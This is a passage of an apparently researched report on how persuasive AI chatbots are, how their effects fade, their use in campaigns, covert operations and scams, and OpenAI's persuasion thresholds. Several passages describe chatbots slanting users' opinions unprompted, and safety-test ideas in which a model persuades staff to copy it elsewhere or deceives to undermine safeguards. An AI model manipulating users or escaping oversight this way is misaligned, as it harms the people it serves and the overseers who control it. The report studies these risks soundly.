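and after ten months it would be 0.39^10, or about 0.008%. An effect of 12.9 pp would shrink to about a thousandth of a point. In the expert contests, AI's effect was still 1.9 pp, or 14%.

Differences in how long participants waited before answering can't explain the difference in results. Some of these participants answered after only five months, but exponential decay would have left less than 1% of the initial attitude change by then.

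A better description might be that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. Suppose 14% of the effect is permanent and the other 86% decays exponentially. To leave 39% in total after one month, the temporary part has to shrink to 25 points out of 86, or 29% of its size, each month:

retention after t months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29^t

| Months after the conversation | Exponential decay | Permanent part plus exponential decay |
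|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 14% |

The second curve necessarily matches the data at one and ten months, because its two parameters come from those data. The contests provide only one later measurement, so the part of the effect that the curve treats as permanent could also be shrinking slowly.

 The permanent part could also be shrinking slowly, since the contests provide only one later measurement.

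The contests also used newer models, longer conversations and ten issues that the debaters had chosen, all of which could affect how fast the attitude change fades. But for 14% of the change to remain after ten months of exponential decay, 82% would have to remain after the first month, about twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found in the UK. Even leaving 3%, the bottom of the interval, would require 71% after the first month. The tail is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. Surveying the same people after a week, a month and a year would show its shape.

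### Why the effect fades

Forgetting is an obvious cause of the attitude change fading. An AI can make dozens of claims in one conversation, and few people could repeat many of them a week later. People can keep an opinion after forgetting the claims behind it, since they often remember what they concluded better than why. But someone who can't remember the reasons is less able to defend the opinion when a friend disagrees.

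People also hear the arguments the chatbot left out from friends, newspapers and political parties. If this is the main reason the attitude change fades, it should fade fastest on subjects that are constantly in the news and slowest on obscure ones. The measured effect can also shrink without anyone returning to their earlier opinion, if the control group later hears the chatbot's arguments and is persuaded by them.

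Some of the initial effect may not have been real attitude change, because participants may have answered to please the researchers. Months later, they would have had little reason to keep doing so. The researchers behind the contests argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. This is a good argument about the 1.9 pp that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 pp that disappeared, since answers given to please would have produced that kind of early loss.

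Nobody had told participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human, so they had about the same reason to be polite to either. If politeness added the same number of points to both groups' results, it would not affect AI's lead over human persuaders. That lead still fell from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4), so about 27% of it remained. Politeness can't easily explain this drop, which suggests that people did change their minds and then largely changed them back.

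### Why conspiracy beliefs may stay corrected

The conspiracy dialogues are the exception among the larger experiments, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that the reduction in belief had not shrunk after two months. Exponential decay at the UK rate would have removed 85% of it by then.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer than changes in policy attitudes because conspiracy theories depend on claims about what happened. Someone who learns of an ordinary explanation for a suspicious photograph can't easily unlearn it and may seldom hear it disputed. A question such as how much to spend on foreign aid is mostly about priorities, and people will soon hear arguments for the other side's priorities again.

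How participants thought about the topic may also matter. They chose the theory themselves, gave their own evidence for it and received responses to that evidence. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to last longer when people have thought them through, a finding the contest researchers also cite. Most policy experiments assigned participants a topic at random, and many participants had probably given theirs little thought.

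These explanations are guesses, because no experiment in the table randomly assigned people to discuss either a conspiracy theory or a policy. The experiments also measured opinions after different delays. A correction that holds for two months may still fade by the tenth month, and the Yale results show that changes in policy opinions can also last fairly well. A useful test would follow people whom a chatbot had talked into a conspiracy theory. If their new belief lasted as long as a correction does, the durability would come from the kind of belief rather than its truth.

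### Do AI's effects fade faster than human ones?

There was reason to expect attitude changes produced by AI to fade sooner than those produced by humans. AI's long, instant messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections than a human's short, slow ones do, and opinions that people have examined less carefully tend not to last as long.

The evidence does not show that AI's effects last longer than those of human persuaders. In the Yale study, the share of the effect that remained was almost identical for the chatbot and the video of a teacher. In the expert contests, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', but the human figure could be anywhere from below zero to 26%, a range that includes the AI figure.

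Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may outlast human influence, but their experiment had no human persuaders. They cite earlier research which found that people who conform to others' opinions typically return to their original views within about three days, but conforming to a group is very different from discussing a moral question for several minutes.

In the contests, both kinds of effect faded at roughly the same rate, so AI roughly kept its relative advantage while the difference in points became small.

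### More than one conversation

Many people talk to chatbots every day, so a single conversation may be the wrong thing to measure. The shape of the decay could matter much more over many conversations than it does for one. Suppose a chatbot argues for the same policy once a month for a year and each conversation initially adds 10 points. With exponential decay at the UK rate, the total effect a month after the last conversation would be about 6 points, compared with 4 points after a single conversation. If 14% of each initial effect were permanent, the total would be about 20 points.

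The second figure assumes that the twelfth conversation would work as well as the first. It probably wouldn't, because the chatbot would run out of new arguments and the people most open to them would already have moved. But Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided attachments to them, like the ones viewers form to television characters. Like most of the other teams, they tested only one conversation, and they note that keeping people talking for longer would also cost a persuader more.

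No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to have either one or several persuasive conversations on the same issue and then compared their opinions months later. Two studies from 2026 come closest. In one, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

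These data can show how people's reactions develop, but they are a weak test of whether persuasion accumulates. The participants judged their own change, and someone who reports a change of 20 out of 100 every week may have moved steadily in one direction or back and forth. The models also had no set stance to promote. They were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and not let the participant change the subject. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, so those who found the conversations irritating or pointless are probably missing.

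The relationship-advice experiment at Google DeepMind gives some support to the idea that trust grows. Akbulut and colleagues found that, over five daily sessions, people rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. This happened whether or not the chatbot had personal data about them. The researchers don't claim that feeling closer caused people to disclose more. The chatbot also wasn't trying to change anyone's opinion on an issue.

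Claude's influence declined over the course of the quiz, which suggests that familiarity can also make people more careful. But misleading arguments are harder to detect when they support a debatable policy than when they support a wrong quiz answer, so users may take much longer to become suspicious.

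## Effect per conversation or cheap reach as the measure of manipulation risk

One conversation with a persuasive chatbot moves people's policy opinions by about 10 points on average, and most of that change fades within months. Researchers who accept these figures still disagree about how much manipulation to expect from AI, because some focus mainly on how small the effect of each conversation is and others on how many conversations a persuader can now afford.

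Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Looking back at 2024, they conclude that the predicted effects, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon", did not appear and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon calls AI's persuasive power "the least of anyone's problems" and worries more about elected leaders who violate the rule of law. Even researchers who measured large effects have doubts about reach. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the team behind the UK chatbot experiments thinks long, information-dense conversations may be especially hard to bring about in ordinary life.

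The 2024 elections are limited evidence about the risk of AI manipulation because fears that year were mainly about mass-produced disinformation, which people can scroll past. Campaigns had barely started to use chatbots that talk to voters. Even an effect too small to notice in election results can decide a close race.

Hause Lin, who led the experiments in three elections, emphasises reach. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, Lin argues that chatbots can talk to far more voters than human campaigners could, reaching millions at once at relatively low cost. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes an "always-on campaign" and suspects that AI's power comes from something other than personalization.

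A model can hold a million conversations at once only if a million people are willing to talk. In the Yale team's trials, finding willing people cost far more than running the model. AI makes conversations cheaper, which helps most when people come to them on their own.

An always-on campaign would also be more worrying if the effects of repeated contacts added up, but this is hard to test. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that detecting the accumulated effect of several doses of partisan media would require an unrealistic number of participants. The same test may be more feasible with chatbots if their effect per contact is larger.

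### Multiplying the factors

Strength per contact and number of contacts are both parts of one calculation:

lasting influence = people reached × share who engage × immediate effect × retention × field discount − what rival persuaders cancel

An immediate effect measured as the increase in the share of people who support something can be converted into a number of supporters. Suppose a campaign contacts 1 million people, 1% of them talk to its chatbot, and support among those 10,000 people rises by 10 percentage points. The campaign initially gains 1,000 supporters. If 40% of that effect remains on election day, 400 are left. If the effect in ordinary life is half what a survey would find, the number falls to 200, and if rivals then win back half of those, the campaign has gained 100 supporters from 1 million contacts.

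Doubling any of the five multiplied factors doubles the result, so their relative importance depends on how far each can plausibly move. The table changes one factor at a time and assumes, in every row but the last, that rivals cancel half.

| Factor | Low value | Supporters gained | High value | Supporters gained | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 10 | 100 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
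| Share who engage | 0.4% | 40 | 50% | 5,000 | 125 |
| Immediate effect | 5 points | 50 | 20 points | 200 | 4 |
| Retention | 14% | 35 | 57% | 143 | 4 |
| Field discount | 1% | 2 | 60% | 120 | 60 |
| Share cancelled by rivals | 90% | 20 | 0% | 200 | 10 |

The values for reach and rivals are invented. The 0.4% is roughly what the Yale team got when it advertised a chatbot without offering a reward, and the 50% stands for a chatbot that people open of their own accord. The retention figures come from follow-up surveys. The field discounts are the lowest and highest answers the Yale team's experts gave for advertisements.

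A persuader can change reach and engagement far more than the other factors, consistent with the argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A model that gained 12 supporters per 100 conversations instead of 10 would be a clear technical improvement, but it would raise the total supporters gained only from 100 to 120. Raising the reply rate from 1% to 2% would increase that total to 200.

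The field discount has a wide range because nobody has measured the right value for chatbots, not because persuaders can choose a higher one. A forecast of total influence from a survey could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even before considering reach.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who engage may not be the ones who would change their minds. Suppose half of the million people already lean toward the cause. They reply at a rate of 1.8%, and the chatbot gains 2 supporters per 100 conversations with them. The others reply at a rate of 0.2%, and the chatbot gains 18 per 100. The average reply rate is still 1% and the average effect 10 points, but the immediate gain is 360 supporters instead of 1,000. This problem doesn't show up in survey experiments because they pay both groups to take part.

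### Campaigns that text voters

Some American campaigns began using chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, which provides rough figures for engagement. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), an NPR story. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives the firm's totals for the election cycle as over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, got about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or about 1.7 per 100.

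All these figures come from the firm or the campaign. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both rates could be right if many responses are a single word, such as a request to stop. Santalucia's figures for long conversations are harder to reconcile, because NPR reports that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, while CBS reports that the same proportion stay for at least an hour.

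The firm's 35,000 conversations have probably had only a small persuasive effect so far. In the American election experiment, one chatbot raised its candidate's share of stated votes by about 1.3 percentage points, estimated as half the gap between the results of the opposing chatbots. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would initially gain about 455 votes. If a third of the effect remains after a month, and the effect is half as large in the field as in the experiment, the gain falls to about 76 votes across all the firm's clients, before subtracting anything for rivals' efforts. Voters know less about candidates in local races, so the effect there may be closer to those found in Canada and Poland, which would raise the total to about 250 votes.

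The conversations also cost too much to be called almost free. Assuming a text costs 4 cents, 86 texts cost about $3.40, close to what the Yale team paid to find one person on Meta who would talk to its chatbot.

Campaigns also use the conversations to learn about voters, which multiplying effect per conversation by reach doesn't measure. The vendor Convos scores each person from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. Parsi's team receives every conversation with its score, and Parsi personally phoned people whom the system rated as strongly opposed. This information could make human canvassing more effective even if the chatbot never changes anyone's mind. Voters may also be telling a campaign more than they realise. Santalucia described a woman who told the chatbot about her parents' racism and said she had never shared the story with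 anyone.

Use is growing quickly from a low base. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half of its 2026 target of 100. But more texting could lower reply rates. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with technology, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns sent too many. A voter in Cleveland said she got up to five political messages a day.

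Alter also thinks chatbots might reach people who don't open the door to canvassers, and there is a little evidence for that. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign that took the opposing side and wanted to talk to them. The descriptions differed in whether they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them.

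On average, people were just as willing to take part with a chatbot as with a human. In the UK, those who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the chatbot. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Average willingness to engage was close to the middle of a seven-point scale in both countries, yet only 1% or 2% of real campaign texts lead to a conversation. Responses to a described encounter are therefore a poor guide to how many people will engage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's comparisons between the descriptions are more informative. People rated outreach by AI as less acceptable than outreach by a human, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the UK. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future (by 0.38 and 0.50 points) and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Using a chatbot may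 therefore drive some people away from a campaign later, even if it gets conversations now.

### What labels change

California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure too. Most states have no such rule. Parsi's campaign says it tells every voter at the start. When CBS News tried a demonstration by Convos, the bot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", and described itself as a digital assistant only after the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker. (The Trump campaign was not involved.)

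Telling people they are talking to AI does little to protect them from persuasion. In the first Yale experiment, Chen and colleagues estimated the difference between a chatbot that called itself an AI and one that posed as a human at 0.00 points on the five-point scale, with an interval of about 1.6 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 100. They cite other teams' studies that also found little effect from saying who or what had written a text.

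Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased seems to reduce its persuasive effect more than telling them it is an AI. In a preregistered American experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the strongest message about the model's political bias cut its persuasive effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The same cut would lower the average effect in the UK chatbot experiments from 9.4 points to 6.8. A label that names the chatbot's sponsor and purpose might therefore reduce persuasion more than one that only says "AI", though the experiment did not test such a label.

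Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that telling people the outreach was meant to persuade increased their sense of threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the UK. Describing the persuader as AI increased it by only 0.19 and 0.27 points, respectively.

AI labels still have value if people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not the labels affect their opinions. But they mainly protect people from manipulation by campaigns that obey the law. Covert operators and scammers will leave them out, and someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI.

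### Covert accounts that post at volume

A covert operation doesn't need anyone to agree to a conversation, since it can post comments where people are already reading. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media might be cheaper than the chatbots they tested. Writing the comments costs almost nothing, but people won't necessarily read them.

Suppose an operation posts 100,000 comments and each appears on 20 screens, for 2 million views. If one view in ten leads someone to read the comment, it has 200,000 readings. If each reading has an immediate effect of 5 percentage points in a survey, and 40% of that effect lasts, the result depends almost entirely on how much of the survey effect carries over to the field. The operation gains 40 supporters if 1% carries over and 560 if 14% does. Both totals assume that every reading is by a different person, but in a real audience many people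 would read more than one comment.

There is little public evidence about such operations. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, and said that none seemed to have gained meaningfully more audience as a result. A developer can only report the operations it notices on its own service, though, and an operator can run an open-weight model without any company monitoring it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites more recent reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. Conversations might have a larger effect per person than comments, but operators would again have to find people who will reply.

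Developers' safeguards probably don't prevent ordinary political argument. When Chen and colleagues tested four leading models in August 2025, the models argued the assigned side in every conversation. The topics were college fees and the minimum wage, on which arguing a side is legitimate. A model can't detect from a single request that the same person is running a thousand accounts.

An operation may also have aims that an opinion survey would miss because they don't require changing anyone's mind about a policy. It could make a fringe view look common, harass people until they stop posting, or discourage one side's supporters from voting.

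### Scams that need only a few victims

A scammer makes money only from people who are convinced enough to pay, and each of them may pay a lot. Persuading a thousand people slightly earns nothing. If a scam reaches a million people and 1 in 10,000 pays $5,000, it takes $500,000 from 100 victims, while the other 99.99% lose nothing.

An average effect can make a scam run by a chatbot look harmless. If one person in 10,000 goes from 0 to 100 in their belief in the scammer's story and nobody else's belief changes, the average shift is 0.01 points. By this measure, a chatbot that moved everyone by 1 point without taking money from anyone would look a hundred times more dangerous.

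Counting victims instead of averaging opinions helps, but a typical experiment is too small to measure rare outcomes. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 participants will fall for the scam. When an event happens to none of n people, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, so zero victims among 1,000 participants is compatible with a rate of 3,000 per million. Researchers would learn more by recruiting the kind of people scammers target than by averaging over the whole population.

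AI may contribute more to scams by lowering labor costs than by being persuasive. Many scams take hours of conversation with people who never pay, and workers have to be paid for those hours. The researchers who ran the 2026 contests mention that the limited supply of human workers has historically been a bottleneck.

Suppose a scam employs a worker at $5 an hour, who spends 10 hours on each person who replies, and 1 in 100 of those people pays $5,000. The labour costs $5,000 per victim, so the scam makes no money. If a chatbot can do the same for $1 per person, the cost per victim falls to $100, or $200 if the chatbot is half as persuasive as the worker. Cheaper conversation can therefore make a scam profitable without any improvement in persuasion.

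In a scam, it also hardly matters whether the persuasion lasts, because the money is gone once the victim pays. The people who could talk the victim out of paying, such as a bank's fraud department or a suspicious daughter, often hear about the scam too late.

### Chatbots that people already consult

Companies with popular chatbots don't have to recruit anybody. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Most of those users aren't asking about politics, but they come back, often for advice, and they choose the subject.

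A slight slant could then matter more than an effective campaign. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 5% of them discuss some policy with it in a given month. If its answers gain 1 supporter per 100 conversations, a tenth of the effect in the campaign example, and 40% of the change lasts, the company gains 20,000 supporters. The campaign gained 200 before rivals cancelled anything. (The 1 point is a guess at the effect in ordinary use, so it needs no further discount.)

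It is unclear whether companies would slant their chatbots on purpose. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that the companies behind the most popular chatbots have tried to make them appear neutral, while others have openly tried to make theirs reflect their owners' views, including Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies. The experiment on perceived bias found that users who suspect bias are harder to persuade. However, in the eBook experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot sensed any bias, so a company with a subtler slant might lose little persuasive effect.

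Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), a model played the user in thousands of conversations with five chatbots, starting from 40 Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations. Another model checked the chatbots' replies for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human replies to the same questions, 63.4% contained at least one.

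The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques includes giving logical reasons, which a good answer to a question about inflation ought to do. This was by far the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. Framing, which appeared in 34.3% of the chatbots' replies, is more worrying because a user may not notice which facts a reply emphasises. Human replies appealed more often to negative emotions or personal experience, and only human replies contained threats.

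The audit involved no real users and measured how often persuasion techniques appear, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Still, it suggests that a company could shift opinion without instructing its chatbot to persuade. If a model gives reasons in most replies, its choice of reasons can influence users, and training can bias that choice by accident.

People outside the company can influence the answers too. According to Campaigns and Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, a Pew survey found that 79% of Americans under 30 see AI summaries in their search results at least occasionally. The article also describes a test in which Google's AI was asked what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, would do about healthcare. It cited nothing from Ciattarelli's website, and its sources included two organisations that had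 endorsed the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill. The article attributes this to the way the site was built, and one example can't show how common the problem is. But a campaign that gets its pages into such summaries reaches voters who were already looking for an answer, without texting any of them.

### Rivals, and who controls the models

In an election, both sides can use the same chatbots. If one campaign holds 60,000 conversations and its opponent 40,000, and every 100 conversations gain 10 supporters, the first gains 6,000 supporters and the second 4,000, a difference of 2,000. If both held the same number of conversations, the gains would cancel out, however persuasive the model was. A more persuasive model would therefore increase the advantage only of a side that held more conversations.

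The balance is different if only one side uses AI. Suppose a voter hears AI argue for a policy and an elite debater argue against it. If the debater's effect in the 2026 contests could simply be subtracted from the AI's, AI would still be 4.6 points ahead. Nobody knows whether the effects do subtract, because all the persuaders in those contests argued for the same side. A voter who hears both cases might ignore the weaker one or give up on the subject.

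Experts told NPR that Republicans are adopting AI faster than Democrats, although the largest totals that NPR and CBS report come from a Democratic firm. Uneven adoption would give one party a temporary lead, which should shrink as the tools spread, since both parties can buy them.

Competition also can't cancel every kind of influence. If each side's chatbots persuade its own supporters to vote or sign petitions, turnout and signatures rise on both sides. Similarly, people targeted by two scammers with different stories aren't protected from either one.

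The researchers who ran the 2026 contests warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. So far, the differences in persuasiveness between leading companies' models look too small for that. In the Yale team's experiment of August 2025, the most persuasive of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4, raised the share in favour of lower college fees by 22.4 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8, making the best model's effect 19% larger. On the minimum wage, the best and worst models gained 15.9 and 11.7 points, a difference of 36%. No company has a method that works everywhere, either. Instructions to focus on information, which had worked well in the UK chatbot experiments, made no clear difference overall and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

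Differences in the number of users can be far larger than that, and a rival can't easily offset them. An opposing campaign can buy advertisements during the same programme or text the same voters, but it can't join a voter's private conversation with a chatbot, and it may never learn that the chatbot's answers favoured one side. Users can ask a second chatbot, but that protects them only if they think to do it and the second company's model doesn't favour the same side.

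## Forecasts of AI persuasion and the safety thresholds built on them

OpenAI set limits in 2023 on how persuasive a model could be before the company would hold it back as dangerous, though it had few large experiments to go by. It dropped those limits in 2025, about a year before researchers reported that AI had beaten expert persuaders.

### Altman's two forecasts

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post got 3.7 million views, according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Altman gave no date and didn't define superhuman persuasion. His forecast would be wrong if superhuman general intelligence came before superhuman persuasion or soon after it.

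Beating the best human persuaders seems a fair test of the forecast's first half, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites an AI debating system from 2021 that could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. By 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations with strangers. The first half has come true if such conversations are enough, but nobody has tested whether AI is also superhuman in speech, with people who already trust someone else, or on high-stakes decisions. The words "well before" can't be assessed until AI with superhuman general intelligence exists.

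Altman made a different forecast on 17 October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried about AI models that "accidentally take over the world". He said that if everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from the world, it may subtly convince them of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

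The experiments partly support each view. Among participants who initially opposed a policy in the 2026 contests, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. This suggests that these participants weren't hard to persuade. But only 1.9 percentage points of AI's average effect remained months later, which fits Cowen's experience better.

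Neither result is much evidence about accidental persuasion, because the models in those contests had instructions to persuade. A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots for a year, then compare their opinions on subjects where the chatbots' answers lean different ways. Detecting a drift of 0.5 percentage points would take about 14,000 people per group, even if researchers also measured opinions at the start. The test would also get harder as Altman's scenario came closer to reality, because there would be no control group if everyone used the same model or heard its answers from friends who did.

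Altman also guessed how many people such a drift could affect. He said 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and suspected the share might be 30% a year later. In his scenario, tripling the number of users would matter about as much as making the model three times as persuasive.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

Less than eight weeks after Altman's first post, OpenAI (2023) introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. The policy covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. Each risk had four levels, and OpenAI aimed to keep every risk at "medium" or below once its safeguards were in place.

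| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Models exceed this |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed or a conversation with a random person | Models exceed this in text (12.9 pp against 4.7 for laypeople) |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Untested |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Not shown in any of the experiments |

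OpenAI called these thresholds speculative, and the line between Medium and High is unclear because the framework doesn't define a "country-wide change agent". Presumably it means someone like a national political leader, whose influence comes largely from an audience, a position and years of trust. A 14-minute experiment can't give a chatbot any of these. A model that beats world champion debaters is above Medium, but nobody can say whether it is High.

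The results fall more clearly short of the Critical level. Changing the minds of 48% of opponents is far from persuading "almost anyone", and supporting a policy is not acting against one's own interest. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is not a serious sacrifice of that interest either.

OpenAI's reasoning was better than its definitions. OpenAI noted that strong persuasion is rare because it takes human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and that a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level for almost nothing. It compared a Medium model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". This is close to the later argument that the low cost of AI conversations matters more than their quality, although it leaves out the cost of finding people willing to talk.

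The framework also sketched tests, with an X in place of each result. One compared donations after reading content by a model and by people. Another used a long-term conversation with a digital "friend", which would be closer to ordinary chatbot use than most published experiments. Several tested whether the model could get particular people to do something harmful, such as getting employees to enter their passwords in response to a phishing email, run code with a hidden back door, or try to copy the model to a new location, or getting a biology lab to approve a subtly dangerous research proposal. An average on an opinion scale would be of little use in predicting whether people would do these things.

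OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations whenever the effective computation behind a model more than doubled. This rule suits persuasion poorly because a doubling has little effect. The UK chatbot experiments found a gain of 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in computation, so a doubling would add 1.59 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.5 pp, which only a very large trial could detect. A change in post-training could increase persuasion much more without triggering a new evaluation. However, OpenAI also promised in the framework to test versions of the model trained for the particular misuse, and such training is likely to produce the bigger gains.

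### Why OpenAI stopped tracking it

Version 2 of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), appeared on 15 April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Persuasion is not among these risks, nor is it on the policy's second list, of risks that need more research before OpenAI can track them properly.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an announcement published the same day, said the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions OpenAI's support for technical standards and state laws on content provenance (records of where media came from). Provenance may help people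 recognise AI content, but telling people that a text came from AI does little to make it less persuasive.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it doesn't meet the criteria for a tracked risk, which has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company didn't discuss how each criterion applies to persuasion, but the experiments are relevant to most of them.

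The best argument for the removal concerns severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A manipulated election could lead to harm on that scale through a war or a disastrous policy, but the chain of causes is long and hard to trace. But the definition doesn't cover damage to democracy itself, so even a proven case of a chatbot deciding a national election wouldn't necessarily qualify.

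The objection that persuasion is hard to measure is weaker. A trial with 3,400 people per group can detect an effect of 1 percentage point and would cost about $16,000 at the Yale team's price of $2.39 per conversation. However, a trial before release can't measure how many people the model will reach.

A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". In April 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. AI has since beaten canvassers paid £140 an hour, which makes it much easier to argue that persuasion is net new. However, most of the attitude change disappears within months, so it is hardly irremediable. Still, an election result stands until the next election, and a scam victim may never get the money back.

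Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was "definitely not okay with" the change. Mowshowitz had considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best parts of the first version, because other companies' similar policies lacked it, and objected that OpenAI had not even put persuasion on the research list.

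That objection is fair whatever one thinks of the severity argument, because the list is meant for risks that don't yet meet the criteria.

The framework still covers persuasion as a step in a cyberattack or an escape from human control, but not as a way to change public opinion. Its research list includes models that carry out long operations on their own, with "successful social engineering attacks when needed", and models that use deception to undermine safeguards. Outside the framework, OpenAI says it continues to study how persuasive its models are and to investigate influence operations.

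### Manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI has since written a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework is the public summary of OpenAI's safety practices under the EU Code. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

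The threshold for severe harm is also far lower here. A single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses qualifies. The definition of manipulation refers directly to democracy.

But the policy sets no levels for manipulation, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. The policy says OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but without levels for manipulation, no result from a persuasion trial would automatically count as unacceptable.

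OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before it. There is a good case for this because reach varies much more than persuasiveness and can be observed only once people use the model. But a company can monitor only its own service, and it is unlikely to investigate whether its model's answers are slanted. It would also struggle to catch the accidental persuasion that Altman described, because there would be no malicious user to find.

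Safety thresholds can change what a company does. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after concluding that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were among the models that argued for the AI side in the expert contests, but beating the experts triggered no action under the 2025 framework.

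The researchers who ran the contests cite Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among warnings that AI able to out-persuade experts could be highly disruptive. In remarks quoted by the University of Birmingham, Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, said her teams keep working on more robust tests of persuasiveness. She also pointed out that the same ability can help people eat better or give up bad habits, which complicates any threshold.

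### How a test can put a model on the wrong side of the line

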